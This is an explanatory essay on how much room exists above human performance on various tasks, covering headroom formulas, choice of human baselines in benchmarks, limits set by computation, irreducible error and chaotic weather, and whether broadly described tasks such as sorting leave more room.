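# How much room there is above human performance, and whether open-ended tasks leave more of it

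## What does it mean for a task to have room above human performance?

Machines already beat people at chess, Go and recalling facts, and many researchers expect AI systems to beat them at most other things in time. How far a system can surpass people depends on the task as well as the system, because only some tasks allow results far better than any human has achieved. The gap between the best human result and the best possible result is usually called headroom.

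A task can have simple rules and still leave a lot of room above human performance. Tic-tac-toe leaves none, because a person who has practised a little never loses, and even the most intelligent opponent imaginable can only draw against them. The rules of arithmetic are about as easy to learn, but a computer has room to do "literally billions of times better" than a person on speed, according to *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, an entry on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles about AI safety and other subjects.

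Katja Grace used this observation as an objection in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, an August 2022 essay on the site of the research group AI Impacts that lists gaps in the argument that superhuman AI would endanger humanity. The argument depends on AI systems far surpassing people at things that bring power, such as designing technology or scheming, which is possible only if there is ample room above human performance. Grace thought it unclear how close humans, or humans with technology, already are to the limits in the domains that matter. "My guess is a lot, but it isn't obvious," she wrote of the amount of headroom, and as far as she knew the question was open. She also described a world with little headroom, where much better commercial decisions add only a little value because most products were already doing most of what they could.

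The *ceiling* of a task is the best result any agent could reach, given the task's rules, its measure and the information available. The *human reference* is the human performance used for comparison, which may be that of a typical person, the best individual, a team, or people with software. *Headroom* is the distance between the human reference and the ceiling on a stated measure. A system is *superhuman* if it is reliably better than the stated human reference on that measure, and *optimal* if it reaches the ceiling. *Task abstraction* is how much a task's description leaves open. "Win this endgame" fixes the means and the measure, while "run a profitable company" names only a goal and may leave more headroom for that reason.

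### Putting a number on it

One way to express headroom is as a share of the whole range of possible scores:

headroom = (ceiling − human) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score of an agent with no skill. If human experts get 85% on a test of four-option questions, where blind guessing gets 25%, their headroom is 15 of the 75 points between guessing and a perfect score, or 20%. A practised tic-tac-toe player has no headroom because they already play perfectly.

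How large an improvement looks depends heavily on the scale used to measure it. A system that goes from 95% correct to 99% gains four percentage points, but it also makes only a fifth as many errors. Someone paid for each correct answer would earn about 4% more, while someone who finds and repairs the wrong ones would have a fifth of the work. Which measure is relevant depends on how the answers are used. Grace's example of a fork also shows how the choice of measure matters. If forks are already 95% as good as they can be, no machine can make one that is twice as good, but a machine might make small improvements more than twice as fast as human designers do.

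The formula can also mislead when scores have no set maximum. If the floor is zero, a ceiling ten times the human result gives a headroom of 90%, and a ceiling a billion times the human result gives 99.9999999%. These percentages are close, even though the second ceiling is a hundred million times higher relative to the human result. The ratio of the ceiling to the human result is more informative in such cases. Often nobody knows the ceiling, and then neither the percentage nor the ratio can be calculated.

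Researchers therefore tend to anchor their scales on the floor and the human, and leave the top open. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, do this for judgement in research. Their benchmark consists of eight open-ended problems from AI research and development. The model under test decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate AI agent, the same in every run, writes the code. Each run gets at most 40 hours of computing on a single graphics processor. A naive submission scores 0, and the best attempt by a human expert scores 1:

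score = (result − naive) / (expert − naive)

A model can score 1.5 on this scale even if nobody knows where the ceiling is. A known ceiling at *c* on the open scale converts to headroom of 1 − 1/*c* on the closed one, so a ceiling twice as far from the floor as the expert gives 50%, and one ten times as far gives 90%. Jaffe and Sherburn required the best achievable score on every task to lie far beyond expert performance. For most of the tasks, the limit is theoretical, such as the prediction error that no model can remove from the data.

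Two measures of the same models show sharply different trends. In final score relative to the expert, the leading models doubled every 14.6 months between 2023 and 2026, with no sign of acceleration. The other measure compares computing time, so a model that takes 20 hours to reach a score the expert needs 40 hours to reach has a multiplier of 2. On that measure, the leading models have doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). The best of them, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, reached 2.3 times the expert baseline, with a wide interval of 1.15 to 4.37. A claim that AI is "pulling away" from human researchers could therefore be based on the computing-time trend, but the final-score trend would give it little support.

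### Between human and optimal

"Superhuman" covers everything from a narrow but reliable win to a billionfold lead. Arbital divides this range into finer categories, mostly with examples from computer chess.

| Level | Meaning | Arbital's example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | The AI can do nothing that its human operators cannot | Chess in 1966, against a master |
| Infrahuman | Weaker overall, with some surprising moves | Chess in 1986, against a master |
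| Par-human | Wins some, loses some | Chess on a home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur |
| High-human | As good as exceptionally competent people | Chess just before 1996 |
| Superhuman | Always wins | Chess in 2006 |
| Efficient | Human advice adds nothing | Chess around 2016 |
| Strongly superhuman | Better by orders of magnitude, or by means that leave human experts shocked | Speed at arithmetic; early signs in Go in 2017 |
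| Optimal | Perfect for the domain | Checkers since 2007 |

The levels are not strictly ordered. "Optimal" compares the AI with the task, while all the other levels compare it with people, so a system can be optimal without being superhuman. For example, a perfect tic-tac-toe program is not superhuman, because people can play tic-tac-toe perfectly too. A system can also be strongly superhuman without being efficient, by Arbital's definitions. It might play far better than any master but still have odd weak spots, where it makes moves that a master can see are wrong, so human advice would still help it.

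The list includes "optimal" because only someone who knows the limits of perfect play can rule out strongly superhuman performance. A single result better than the human reference is enough to show that a task has headroom, and the size of the improvement is a lower bound on how much there was. A long run of failures to beat humans does not show that a task has little headroom, because that requires knowing something about the best possible performance.

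It can also be hard to tell which of the upper levels a system has reached. Manheim points out in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that a grandmaster who plays against a chess program cannot necessarily tell whether it is slightly or enormously better than the best humans. This matters little in chess, because programs can be compared by playing each other. But when a task can only be judged by human experts, an answer they can't understand may look like a mistake to them.

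### Which humans

People differ widely in ability, so headroom above "humans" could mean several quantities. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* collects evidence on these differences. A 1957 study found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. In one Putnam mathematics competition, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Chess players' Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings, range from about 800 for a beginner to about 2800 for a world champion. AI Impacts contrasts these figures with the view, defended by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, that the village idiot and Einstein are almost side by side on the scale of possible minds.

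The figures do count against that picture, at least for the space below humans. They don't measure the space above, which AI Impacts explicitly leaves aside. Extrapolating from the spread of human ability wouldn't be safe either. Breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it run worse, but an engineer learns very little from that about how to make it run better. If harmful mutations account for much of the difference between people, the same is true of brains. The best performers might be the people with the fewest faults, and a wide range of ability would then be compatible with a ceiling just above them or very far above them.

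The width of the human range affects how one reads a record of AI progress. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) finds that machines took about 49 years to get from beginner level in 1957 to above the highest human rating in 2006, though the early ratings come from a graph without sources. In image classification, scored by whether the right label is among five guesses, machines went from untrained to trained human level in three years, from 2012 to 2015. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports a median score of 81% for five people without training, while the better of two trained annotators in an earlier study had an error rate of 5.1%. If the ceiling is 100%, headroom is about 19 percentage points above the untrained level and 5 above the trained level. Neither number is well supported, because the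 first comes from five acquaintances and the second from one diligent annotator.

On Atari video games, the choice of reference changes the answer much more. The customary scale sets random play at 0% and a human baseline at 100%, but the baseline player was closer to a beginner than to a champion. A median score of about 200% across the games, which the well-known game-playing system Rainbow achieved, therefore doesn't show superhuman play. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) put human world records for 58 games on the same scale and got a median of about 4,400%. By the conversion above, headroom over the baseline was at least 98% on the median game, and human players had already achieved that 98%.

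Language tests often used an even weaker human reference. IBM's Deep Blue played chess against Garry Kasparov, whereas SuperGLUE, a set of ten tests of language understanding, compared systems with paid annotators. By 2023 the best systems were ahead of the annotators on six of the ten tests. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined how the human scores were obtained in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* On one reading test, the average pay was $3.60 an hour. On another test, the annotators had answered only 3% of the questions that the machines had to answer. Beating such a score gives little idea of how well a careful, well-paid reader could do.

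The human reference can also be a team. In 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI brought about forty strong mathematics students and subject experts to MIT, split them into eight teams, and gave them four and a half hours for 23 problems from its FrontierMath benchmark. They could use the internet but no generative AI. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that the average team solved 19% of the problems, and that the eight teams together solved 35%, counting every problem that at least one team solved. OpenAI's o4-mini-medium, then among the strongest systems, solved 22%, which was above the team average but well below the combined score. The combined score favours the humans, who in effect get eight attempts at each problem, while the average puts them at a disadvantage because no team had an expert in every field. Epoch AI concluded that the right baseline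 was ambiguous and probably lay between the two.

Some recent benchmarks state which human performance they use as a reference and build it into the score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive games, and *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes testing each game on ten members of the public. The reference for each level is the upper-median player by number of actions among those who finished (the third of five, for example). According to *VISTA* (2026), a paper on software that helps models play such games, the score for a completed level is the reference player's action count divided by the agent's, then squared, up to a maximum of 1.15. Squaring makes the score more sensitive to the choice of reference. Suppose five people finish a level and the best needs half as many actions as the third. An agent that matches the third player scores 1, but it would score 0.25 if the best player were the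 reference.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes a standard reference: a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. It would report what share of them a system outperforms. The paper also considers the stricter test of matching the best person in the sample, but notes that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. Any comparison with "the best human" faces this difficulty, because the best of ten people is usually worse than the best of ten million. The champion of a popular game like chess, which millions have played, is therefore a far more demanding reference than the champion of a task that few have ever practised. Hardly anyone labels images for sport, for example, and AI Impacts says nobody knows how well a highly talented and trained person could do it.

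Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose using the whole world population as the reference. They rate a question's difficulty on a logarithmic scale, by the share of people who would get it right. In base 10, a question is at level 2 if one person in a hundred can answer it and at level 3 if one in a thousand can. A language model estimates these shares by extrapolating from tests on narrower groups. The scale separates typical people from rare experts much better than a percentage does, but it can't measure room above human performance, because a question that nobody alive can answer has no finite level.

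All of these references are people working without AI. Grace argues that this is the wrong comparison for judging whether AI systems could overpower humanity, because the relevant humans have the best tools of the day and their performance improves as those tools do. She wrote that an AI system that made art on its own initiative would have been much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of late 2022 with an image generator. Unaided performance also changes, because people learn from machines. AI Impacts suspects that the highest human chess rating on record, Magnus Carlsen's 2882 in 2014, is higher than it would have been without chess programs.

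People usually work together on the things that bring power. In Grace's example, the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, and we should not expect a machine somewhat cleverer than any one of them to build a better weapon by itself. Even if it were much better than an individual physicist, it would still be far behind the whole project.

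## What sets the limit on how well a task can be done?

Grace thinks a task is likely to have little headroom if people know what the best performance looks like and can get close to it, if they already get most of the value, or if further improvement quickly becomes intractable. Leaving aside contests between opponents, she thinks a task is likely to have a lot if thinking takes up most of the time and finishing twice as fast is worth twice as much, if theory suggests that the best possible performance is far beyond any yet seen, or if people use very inefficient methods, as in mental arithmetic. People can keep only a few digits in their heads, which looks like a quirk of human memory rather than a difficulty in arithmetic, so one could perhaps have predicted before calculators existed that machines would be much faster.

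The cause of a ceiling matters because it determines whether the ceiling can move. Ceilings set by logic or physics are permanent, but others move when people's needs change or someone collects better data.

### Known optima and value that levels off

The best possible performance at solving a Rubik's cube is known on several measures, and the headroom above people ranges from close to zero to quite large depending on which is used. Practised people solve almost every cube they pick up, so no machine can be much more reliable. Mathematicians showed in 2010 that 20 turns are enough for any starting position, whereas people solving for speed usually take 50 or more. The fastest people need a few seconds, and the fastest machines need a fraction of a second.

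Physical laws can also set the limit. Grace mentions extracting calories from fuel. No method can extract more heat than the fuel contains, and a good modern boiler already captures over 90% of it.

The ceiling in her fork example comes instead from what people want a fork for. Someone could go on making forks lighter or stronger forever, but people eating dinner would stop noticing. This kind of limit can shift. For example, extra pixels on a television add nothing once the viewer's eye can't separate them, but they become valuable again in a headset a few centimetres from the eye.

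### Problems that take too long to compute

Some tasks have a perfect answer that would take too long to find. The standard example is the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 20 cities there are about 60 million billion possible routes, and each extra city multiplies that number. For many problems of this kind, the time that known exact methods need grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If that time doubles with each added item, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more items in the same time.

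This is a real limit, but it rarely says much about headroom above people. The theory concerns exact answers to the worst cases, and for many practical problems an answer within a few percent of the best is much easier to find. Nor does anything in the theory put the barrier near human ability. By 2006, software had found a provably shortest tour of 85,900 points, which no person could do by hand. Against people who already use such software, a cleverer system would have much less to gain. (Hardware also puts a floor under the time a program can take, however well someone writes it.)

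### Missing information and irreducible error

In prediction, the ceiling usually lies well below a perfect score. The Brier score is a common measure of probability forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If an event has a true chance *p* and the forecaster states *f*, the expected score is

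p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The term (*f* − *p*)² is the forecaster's own error, which is zero when *f* equals *p*. The term *p*(1 − *p*) is called the irreducible error because it doesn't contain *f*, so no forecaster can reduce it. When events truly have a 70% chance, a perfect forecaster says 70% every time and still has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

Suppose a human expert gives each of these events an 80% chance. Their expected score is 0.22, only 0.01 worse than the best achievable expected score. Treating a score of zero as the ceiling would put the room for improvement at 0.22, which is 22 times the true figure.

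"Irreducible" means irreducible with the information at hand. Suppose a new measurement divides the same events into two equal groups, one with a 95% chance and the other with a 45% chance. The average chance is still 70%, but a perfect forecaster who sees the measurement has an expected score of 0.0475 on the first group and 0.2475 on the second, or 0.1475 overall. The measurement lowers the limit from 0.21 to 0.1475 without any improvement in reasoning. An AI system can therefore outscore people either by making better use of the same information or by having more of it. The second advantage may disappear if the people get the same data.

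### How far a judge falls short of the limit

The lens model, which grew out of the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, separates the predictability of the outcome from the faults of the person predicting it. A judge sees a set of cues, as an admissions tutor sees grades and test results, and estimates an outcome such as later success. An analyst then fits two linear formulas to the cues, one that predicts the real outcomes and one that predicts the judge's estimates. The lens model equation connects them:

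achievement = G · Re · Rs + C · √(1 − Re²) · √(1 − Rs²)

Achievement is the correlation between the judge's estimates and the outcomes. *Re* is the correlation between the outcomes and the formula that predicts them, so it measures how predictable the outcomes are from these cues. *Rs* is the correlation between the judge's estimates and the formula that predicts those estimates, so it measures how consistently the judge applies their own rule. *G* is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, and it is high when the judge gives each cue about the right weight. The last term covers anything the judge picks up that a linear formula misses, and *C* is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained.

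With that term at zero, *Re* = 0.7, *G* = 0.9 and *Rs* = 0.8, achievement is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504.

| Change to the judge | G | Rs | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.504 |
| Right weights, same inconsistency | 1 | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| Same weights, perfect consistency | 0.9 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |

Consistency alone closes nearly two thirds of the gap. A simple program that applied this judge's rule the same way every time would therefore beat the judge without any extra information. This is one reason to expect some room for improvement on routine human judgement, even where outcomes are hard to predict.

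The limit of 0.7 applies only to linear use of these cues. A more flexible method might exceed it if the cues interact, and adding a cue could raise *Re*.

### Weather

Chaos is a special case of missing information. The laws that govern the atmosphere are well known, but small errors in the measured starting state grow until the forecast is useless. If errors double at a fixed rate, each halving of the initial error extends the useful forecast by one doubling time, so better measurement always helps a little. In the strict sense of the butterfly effect, however, the smallest errors grow fastest, so each halving adds less time than the one before. If the first halving added two days, the second one day, the third half a day and so on, even infinitely precise measurement would add only four days in total.

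Grace used the weather as an example of low headroom: "AI probably can't predict the weather much further out than humans." The human reference here is meteorologists with physics simulations on supercomputers, who can often make useful forecasts seven to ten days ahead. The conventional limit is about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces that limit to a 1966 study of an early atmospheric simulation in which errors doubled every five days. It also cites more recent simulation studies that put the limit at about 15 to 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

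AI models have improved forecasts within those two weeks. In 2024, Google DeepMind's GenCast beat the leading European forecasting centre's system on 97.2% of 1,320 measures in forecasts up to 15 days ahead, according to WLRN's *Google introduces AI agent that aces 15-day weather forecasts* (2024). *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) states as background that AI models have surpassed physics simulations on standard measures up to 15 days ahead. Semafor's *AI weather startup outperforms official forecasts* relays a stronger claim, that five-day forecasts from the company WindBorne are as accurate as one-day forecasts from the best physics models. That would be a large gain if it holds up, but still well within the two-week window.

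A 15-day weather forecast can beat a rival's without being good. Meteorologists usually call a forecast useful as long as its predicted departures from the seasonal average correlate with the actual ones at 0.6 or more. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that their own AI model met this standard for 9.1 days and Pangu-Weather for 9.3. If the limit is around 15 days, useful forecasts may be able to extend five or six days further, though studies that estimate the limit don't all use the same cut-off.

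Most of the progress so far in forecasting beyond two weeks comes from predicting something easier than daily weather. A system from MIT, Microsoft Research and the University of Toronto corrects the habitual errors of existing models two to six weeks ahead. Alto Adige's *Con l'IA possibili le previsioni meteo fino a 6 settimane* reports that it took first place in an international competition run by the European centre. But it predicts whether a week will be warmer, colder, wetter or drier than normal, not whether it will snow on a given day. According to CBS News' *MIT researchers use AI to improve weather forecasts up to 6 weeks in advance*, its improvement over historical averages was twice that of a leading model. That improvement is still small, and Judah Cohen, one of the project's leaders, calls the accuracy modest.

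Vonich and Hakim's results challenge the limit most directly. They used GraphCast, another DeepMind model, to make "hindcasts", or forecasts of weather that has already happened, from 732 starting times in 2020. For each one, they compared the forecast with what happened, worked out which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error, made those changes and repeated this many times. The error at ten days fell by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. In a set of 61 hindcasts with more precise arithmetic, useful skill lasted 27.5 days.

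Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method requires knowing the outcome. Vonich and Hakim claim that a starting state exists from which the model tracks the real weather for about four weeks, and they argue that no such state should exist if the butterfly effect imposed a limit of two weeks. The adjustments were also about as large as ordinary measurement errors, and on average they formed a physically sensible pattern, a stronger circulation of air in the tropics.

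The main objection is that the adjustments may have made up for GraphCast's own faults as well as for errors in the measurements. To test this, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, and its error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. The error fell by only 1–2% when they gave every starting state the same average adjustment, the part a forecaster might hope to reuse.

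Vonich and Hakim's follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), strengthens the objection. They adjusted the model instead of the starting state, again with knowledge of the outcome. Over ten days, this reduced the error by 76%, compared with 79% for adjusting the starting state and 80% for adjusting both. Adjusting the model separately for each day of the forecast reduced it by 87%. So we can't tell from the size of the improvement whether the original error was in the measurements or in the model. With enough freedom to adjust, some of the improvement may also be overfitting, meaning that the method fits the details of one known sequence without learning anything that carries over to another. Vonich and Hakim now say that this casts doubt on their reading of the 30-day result.

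AI models may also be unsuited to measuring this ceiling. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent ones and found that they are poor at reproducing the rapid early growth of very small errors. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace this to the training data, which leave out the smallest and fastest motions of the air. The models learn the average effect of those motions on large-scale weather, but not the errors those motions produce. Leaving out these errors seems to make forecasts more accurate. The version of Pangu-Weather that steps forward 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version with one-hour steps, whose error growth is more like that of a physics simulation, gives useful forecasts for only 2.0 days.

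The four-week hindcasts may be weak evidence, because we can't use a model without the butterfly effect to test whether that effect limits the real atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim suggest instead that small-scale errors may have little influence on large-scale weather, so the models lose nothing important by ignoring them. Their hindcasts followed the real atmosphere rather than a simulated one, which gives this view some support, but making them required data on the weather they were meant to predict.

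Grace's guess has held up so far for day-to-day weather. AI has made forecasts within the old time range better and much cheaper, but has not extended that range very far. Still, past arguments about limits in this field deserve some suspicion. Hassanzadeh and colleagues mention an earlier estimate that forecasting the weather from past data alone would need about 10³⁰ years of records, whereas current AI models learn from about 40. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day almost identical to today, so the limit applied only to that method, although people had taken it as a limit on the task.

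### Life outcomes

People's lives are harder to predict than the weather, and there are no equations to start from. The best-known attempt to measure how well they can be predicted is the Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020). It used a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. The organisers gave researchers nearly 13,000 variables on each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. For half of the families, they also gave six outcomes from age 15: the child's school grades and "grit" (perseverance), whether the household had suffered material hardship or eviction, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. Researchers then had to predict the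 same outcomes for families whose results the organisers had withheld.

In all, 160 teams submitted predictions, many of them using modern machine learning. The organisers scored the predictions by R², which is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect prediction. The best entries reached only about 0.2 for material hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They only slightly beat a simple regression with four variables chosen by an expert. The teams used very different methods but tended to make large errors on the same families.

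An R² of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45, and an R² of 0.05 to about 0.22. If the best entry were the best possible one, *Re* in the lens model would be about that low. The Challenge can't quite establish that it was, because a better method might still find something that all 160 teams missed. But when so many approaches to the same data perform so similarly, the low accuracy is more likely due to the data than to a lack of skill.

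To find out what was missing, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks*, later interviewed 40 of the families and combined what they learned with a mathematical breakdown of the prediction error into two parts. The first part is irreducible with the data at hand. Some causes came after the last survey, at age nine, such as a death in the family when the child was twelve. Others were left out of the survey or measured badly. The second part is learning error, which remains because a few thousand families are too few to reveal how thousands of variables combine. More families would reduce the learning error, and better questions would reduce some of the first part, but not the error caused by later events. Forty interviews can't show how large each part is, so nobody knows how far the limit on accuracy would rise with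 much richer data.

The Challenge also compared statistical models with a simple regression, and not with the predictions of people who knew the families, such as teachers or social workers. Those people might do worse than the regression because they are inconsistent, or better because they know things that weren't in the survey. So although the low scores suggest that an AI system with the same data couldn't be very accurate, they don't show how far it could surpass a person.

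### Is human level a natural limit?

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that they expect AI to far surpass human performance in relatively few real-world cognitive tasks, because they think many others have high irreducible error and people are already close to the limit. Their examples of such tasks are predicting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interests.

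The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster progress, accepts in its reply that irreducible error exists but sees no reason to place it at the human level. One of its arguments is that evolution on the African savanna didn't reward our ancestors for getting the best possible Brier score, so it would be a strange coincidence if they had ended up able to get one. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that Magnus Carlsen, who may be the greatest human chess player ever, is good only by human standards, since it is no longer particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better. The paper argues that people are specialists in what their ancestors needed to survive, and that they feel like generalists because they can't see what they are missing.

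They also report an objection from Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that a human brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. That may be true, but it has little bearing on headroom, which is a comparison between people and machines with realistic amounts of time and memory. A person could work through a chess program's calculations by hand, but would need paper and a few thousand years.

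The evolutionary argument is good evidence that the limit on performance is rarely exactly at human level, but it doesn't show how far above that level the limit is. It does suggest that people are more likely to fall well short of the limit at tasks that are recent, abstract or heavy on memory than at recognising faces or walking over rough ground. Even for old skills such as running, evolution produced only what worked well enough with the materials available, and cheetahs are still much faster than people.

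The AI Futures Project's other argument is that people keep breaking records. The best person in a village of 100 loses to the best in a city of a million, who loses to the best in the world, and better tools raise the record further. On this view, the current champion's performance shouldn't be mistaken for the limit, just as the fastest human's running speed of 25 miles an hour shouldn't be mistaken for the speed of light.

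Broken records prove that the earlier champions were below the ceiling, but they are weaker evidence about how much room is left. If each person's score is an independent draw from the same distribution, the hundredth person has a 1 in 100 chance of setting a record, and the expected number of records after *n* people is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. This comes to about 5 after 100 people and 14 after a million, whether or not there is a ceiling. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the best of 100 people gets about 99 on average and the best of a million about 99.9999, so people keep breaking records even when there is almost no room left to improve. If instead the distribution has a long tail, in which a quarter as many people reach each doubling of the score, the best of a million will typically score about 100 times as high as the best of 100. The argument therefore depends on the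 long tail, which the AI Futures Project assumes for human talent in general. For any particular task, it would help to know whether each new record beats the old one by as much as before.

When a record stops improving, that is evidence only about the limits of the kind of competitor who set it. Mike Powell's long jump of 8.95 metres in 1991 stood for more than thirty years, which suggests that people are near the limit of what human legs can do, but it doesn't show how far a machine built to jump could go.

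The best reply to the AI Futures Project is that human performance depends on more than evolution. People practise, copy each other, write down what works and build tools for as long as there is something to gain. If a task is easy enough, they improve until they reach the limit, so it would be no coincidence to find them exactly there. People did not evolve to play tic-tac-toe or solve Rubik's cubes, but they have reached the limit at tic-tac-toe and very nearly reached it at solving the cube reliably.

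Even with practice, people reach some limits only part of the time. In the usual form of professional darts, a player has to score exactly 501 to win a leg, which takes at least nine darts. Leading players manage this now and then, so the best human result on a single leg is already optimal. Over a season, however, they average around 100 points for every three darts, whereas a player who always finished in nine would average 167. A machine could therefore do much better than leading players overall by throwing more consistently, without ever beating their best leg.

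For most of the tasks Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind, the optimum is unknown, and having evolved for a task or practiced it doesn't establish how close people are to the optimum. Comparing very different performers is more informative, because if they all reach the same limit, the cause is probably something they share. Cyclists go faster than runners, so the limit on running speed comes from the legs. The 160 teams in the Fragile Families Challenge did reach a similar limit, but they all had the same data, which is a reason to suspect the data before concluding that lives are unpredictable.

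## Does describing a task more broadly leave more room?

The description of a task can limit performance, just as missing data can. A chess player who has to win a particular endgame must start from the pieces on the board, whereas a manager who has to run a profitable company can choose what to sell, whom to hire and which rivals to avoid. These examples suggest but don't establish that broad tasks leave more room above human performance than narrow ones.

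Grace says that headroom "varies by task", but the kinds of task she lists don't correspond to narrow and broad descriptions. A general argument for the conclusion would compare a narrow description, A, with a broader one, B, and would need three premises:

1. B allows every method that A allows.
2. The measure of success and the circumstances are the same under both.
3. People do equally well under both.

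If the first two premises are true, the ceiling under B is at least as high as under A, because anyone given B can still use the best method for A. If the third premise is also true, headroom under B is at least as large as under A.

The third premise is usually false, because people also do better when they have more freedom. Headroom grows only if the ceiling rises by more than the human result does:

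change in headroom = rise in ceiling − rise in human result

Suppose a delivery driver takes 60 minutes on a fixed route, while the best possible driver would take 50. If drivers may choose any route, the best possible time might fall to 40 minutes, but a driver with satellite navigation might take 42. The best possible time would then have improved by 10 minutes and the human time by 18, so headroom would have shrunk from 10 minutes to 2.

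The answer can also depend on whether headroom is measured as a difference or a ratio. If a wider choice of investments raises a fund manager's profit from £10 million to £100 million, and the best possible profit from £20 million to £150 million, the difference between them grows from £10 million to £50 million. But the ratio of the best possible profit to the manager's profit falls from 2 to 1.5.

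The second premise often fails as well. "Win this endgame" and "run a profitable company" have no measure in common, so the argument can't be used to compare them.

### Sorting five items

Sorting shows what happens to a well-understood task as its description gets broader. The narrowest version is to put five items in order with as few comparisons as possible. Five items can start in 120 orders. Each comparison has two results, so six comparisons can distinguish at most 2⁶ = 64 orders, and seven can distinguish at most 128. Any method therefore needs at least seven comparisons in the worst case.

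A method that Ford and Johnson published in 1959 sorts five items in exactly seven comparisons. It compares two pairs of items, then compares the larger items from each pair. These three comparisons put three of the items in order. Placing the fifth item among those three takes two more comparisons, and placing the remaining item takes another two. There is no headroom above a person who knows this method.

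*Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements* (Stober and Weiß, 2022) reports that the same counting argument gives the exact minimum number of comparisons for up to 11 items. For 12 items it gives 29, but the true minimum is 30. The computer scientist Donald Knuth conjectured that 45 comparisons would be enough for 16 items, but Stober and Weiß showed by an exhaustive computer search that 46 are necessary, the number Ford and Johnson's method already achieved. For 47 items, a method better than Ford and Johnson's exists, so even a very narrow task can have a little headroom.

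Leaving the method out of a task's description can create headroom without changing the ceiling. Someone asked only to put five playing cards in order will probably pick them up one at a time and compare each with the cards already in their hand, which can take ten comparisons. Ford and Johnson's method takes at most seven, so the headroom above that person is three comparisons. That headroom would disappear if the instructions explained the method.

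### Making the sorting routine faster

Programmers usually care how long sorting takes, and the number of comparisons is a poor guide to that. A processor starts work on the next instructions before it has the result of a comparison, so it has to guess which branch to follow, and wrong guesses waste time. Branches that depend on the data are hard to predict, according to *A New Implementation for std sort* (2023), a presentation from LLVM, an open-source project that maintains compilers and programming libraries.

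Fast routines for a few items therefore often use a sorting network, which is a fixed sequence of steps that each compare two items and swap them if they are out of order. A network for five items has nine steps, two more than the minimum number of comparisons, but it avoids branches. On an ordinary PC processor, each step takes four instructions. Loading and storing the five numbers takes another ten, for a total of 46.

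Google DeepMind's AlphaDev found shorter sorting programs. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) turned the task into a single-player game. Each move adds an instruction to the program, and the player earns a reward for sorting test inputs correctly and for keeping the program short or fast. AlphaDev learned by trial and error, starting with no examples of human programs.

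| Number of items | Instructions in the human benchmark | Instructions in AlphaDev's program |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 17 |
| 4 | 28 | 28 |
| 5 | 46 | 42 |

The instruction saved for three items is an example of the kind of improvement that was still possible. At one point, the standard network computes the smallest of A, B and C. AlphaDev's program computes only the smaller of A and B, which is enough because an earlier step has already put B and C in order.

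Mankowitz and colleagues also claimed to have proved, by a search covering roughly 10³² programs, that no program for three items could have fewer than 17 instructions. A month later, Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, published one with 14 instructions, which uses a loop, and one with 15 that has no branches. The DeepMind team had worked with only a subset of the processor's instructions. Neri's 15-instruction program uses others, and looks up where each number should go in a small table. The first two premises hold here, since the measure stayed the same and the set of permitted methods grew, and the minimum did fall. (The count ignores the memory that the table takes up.)

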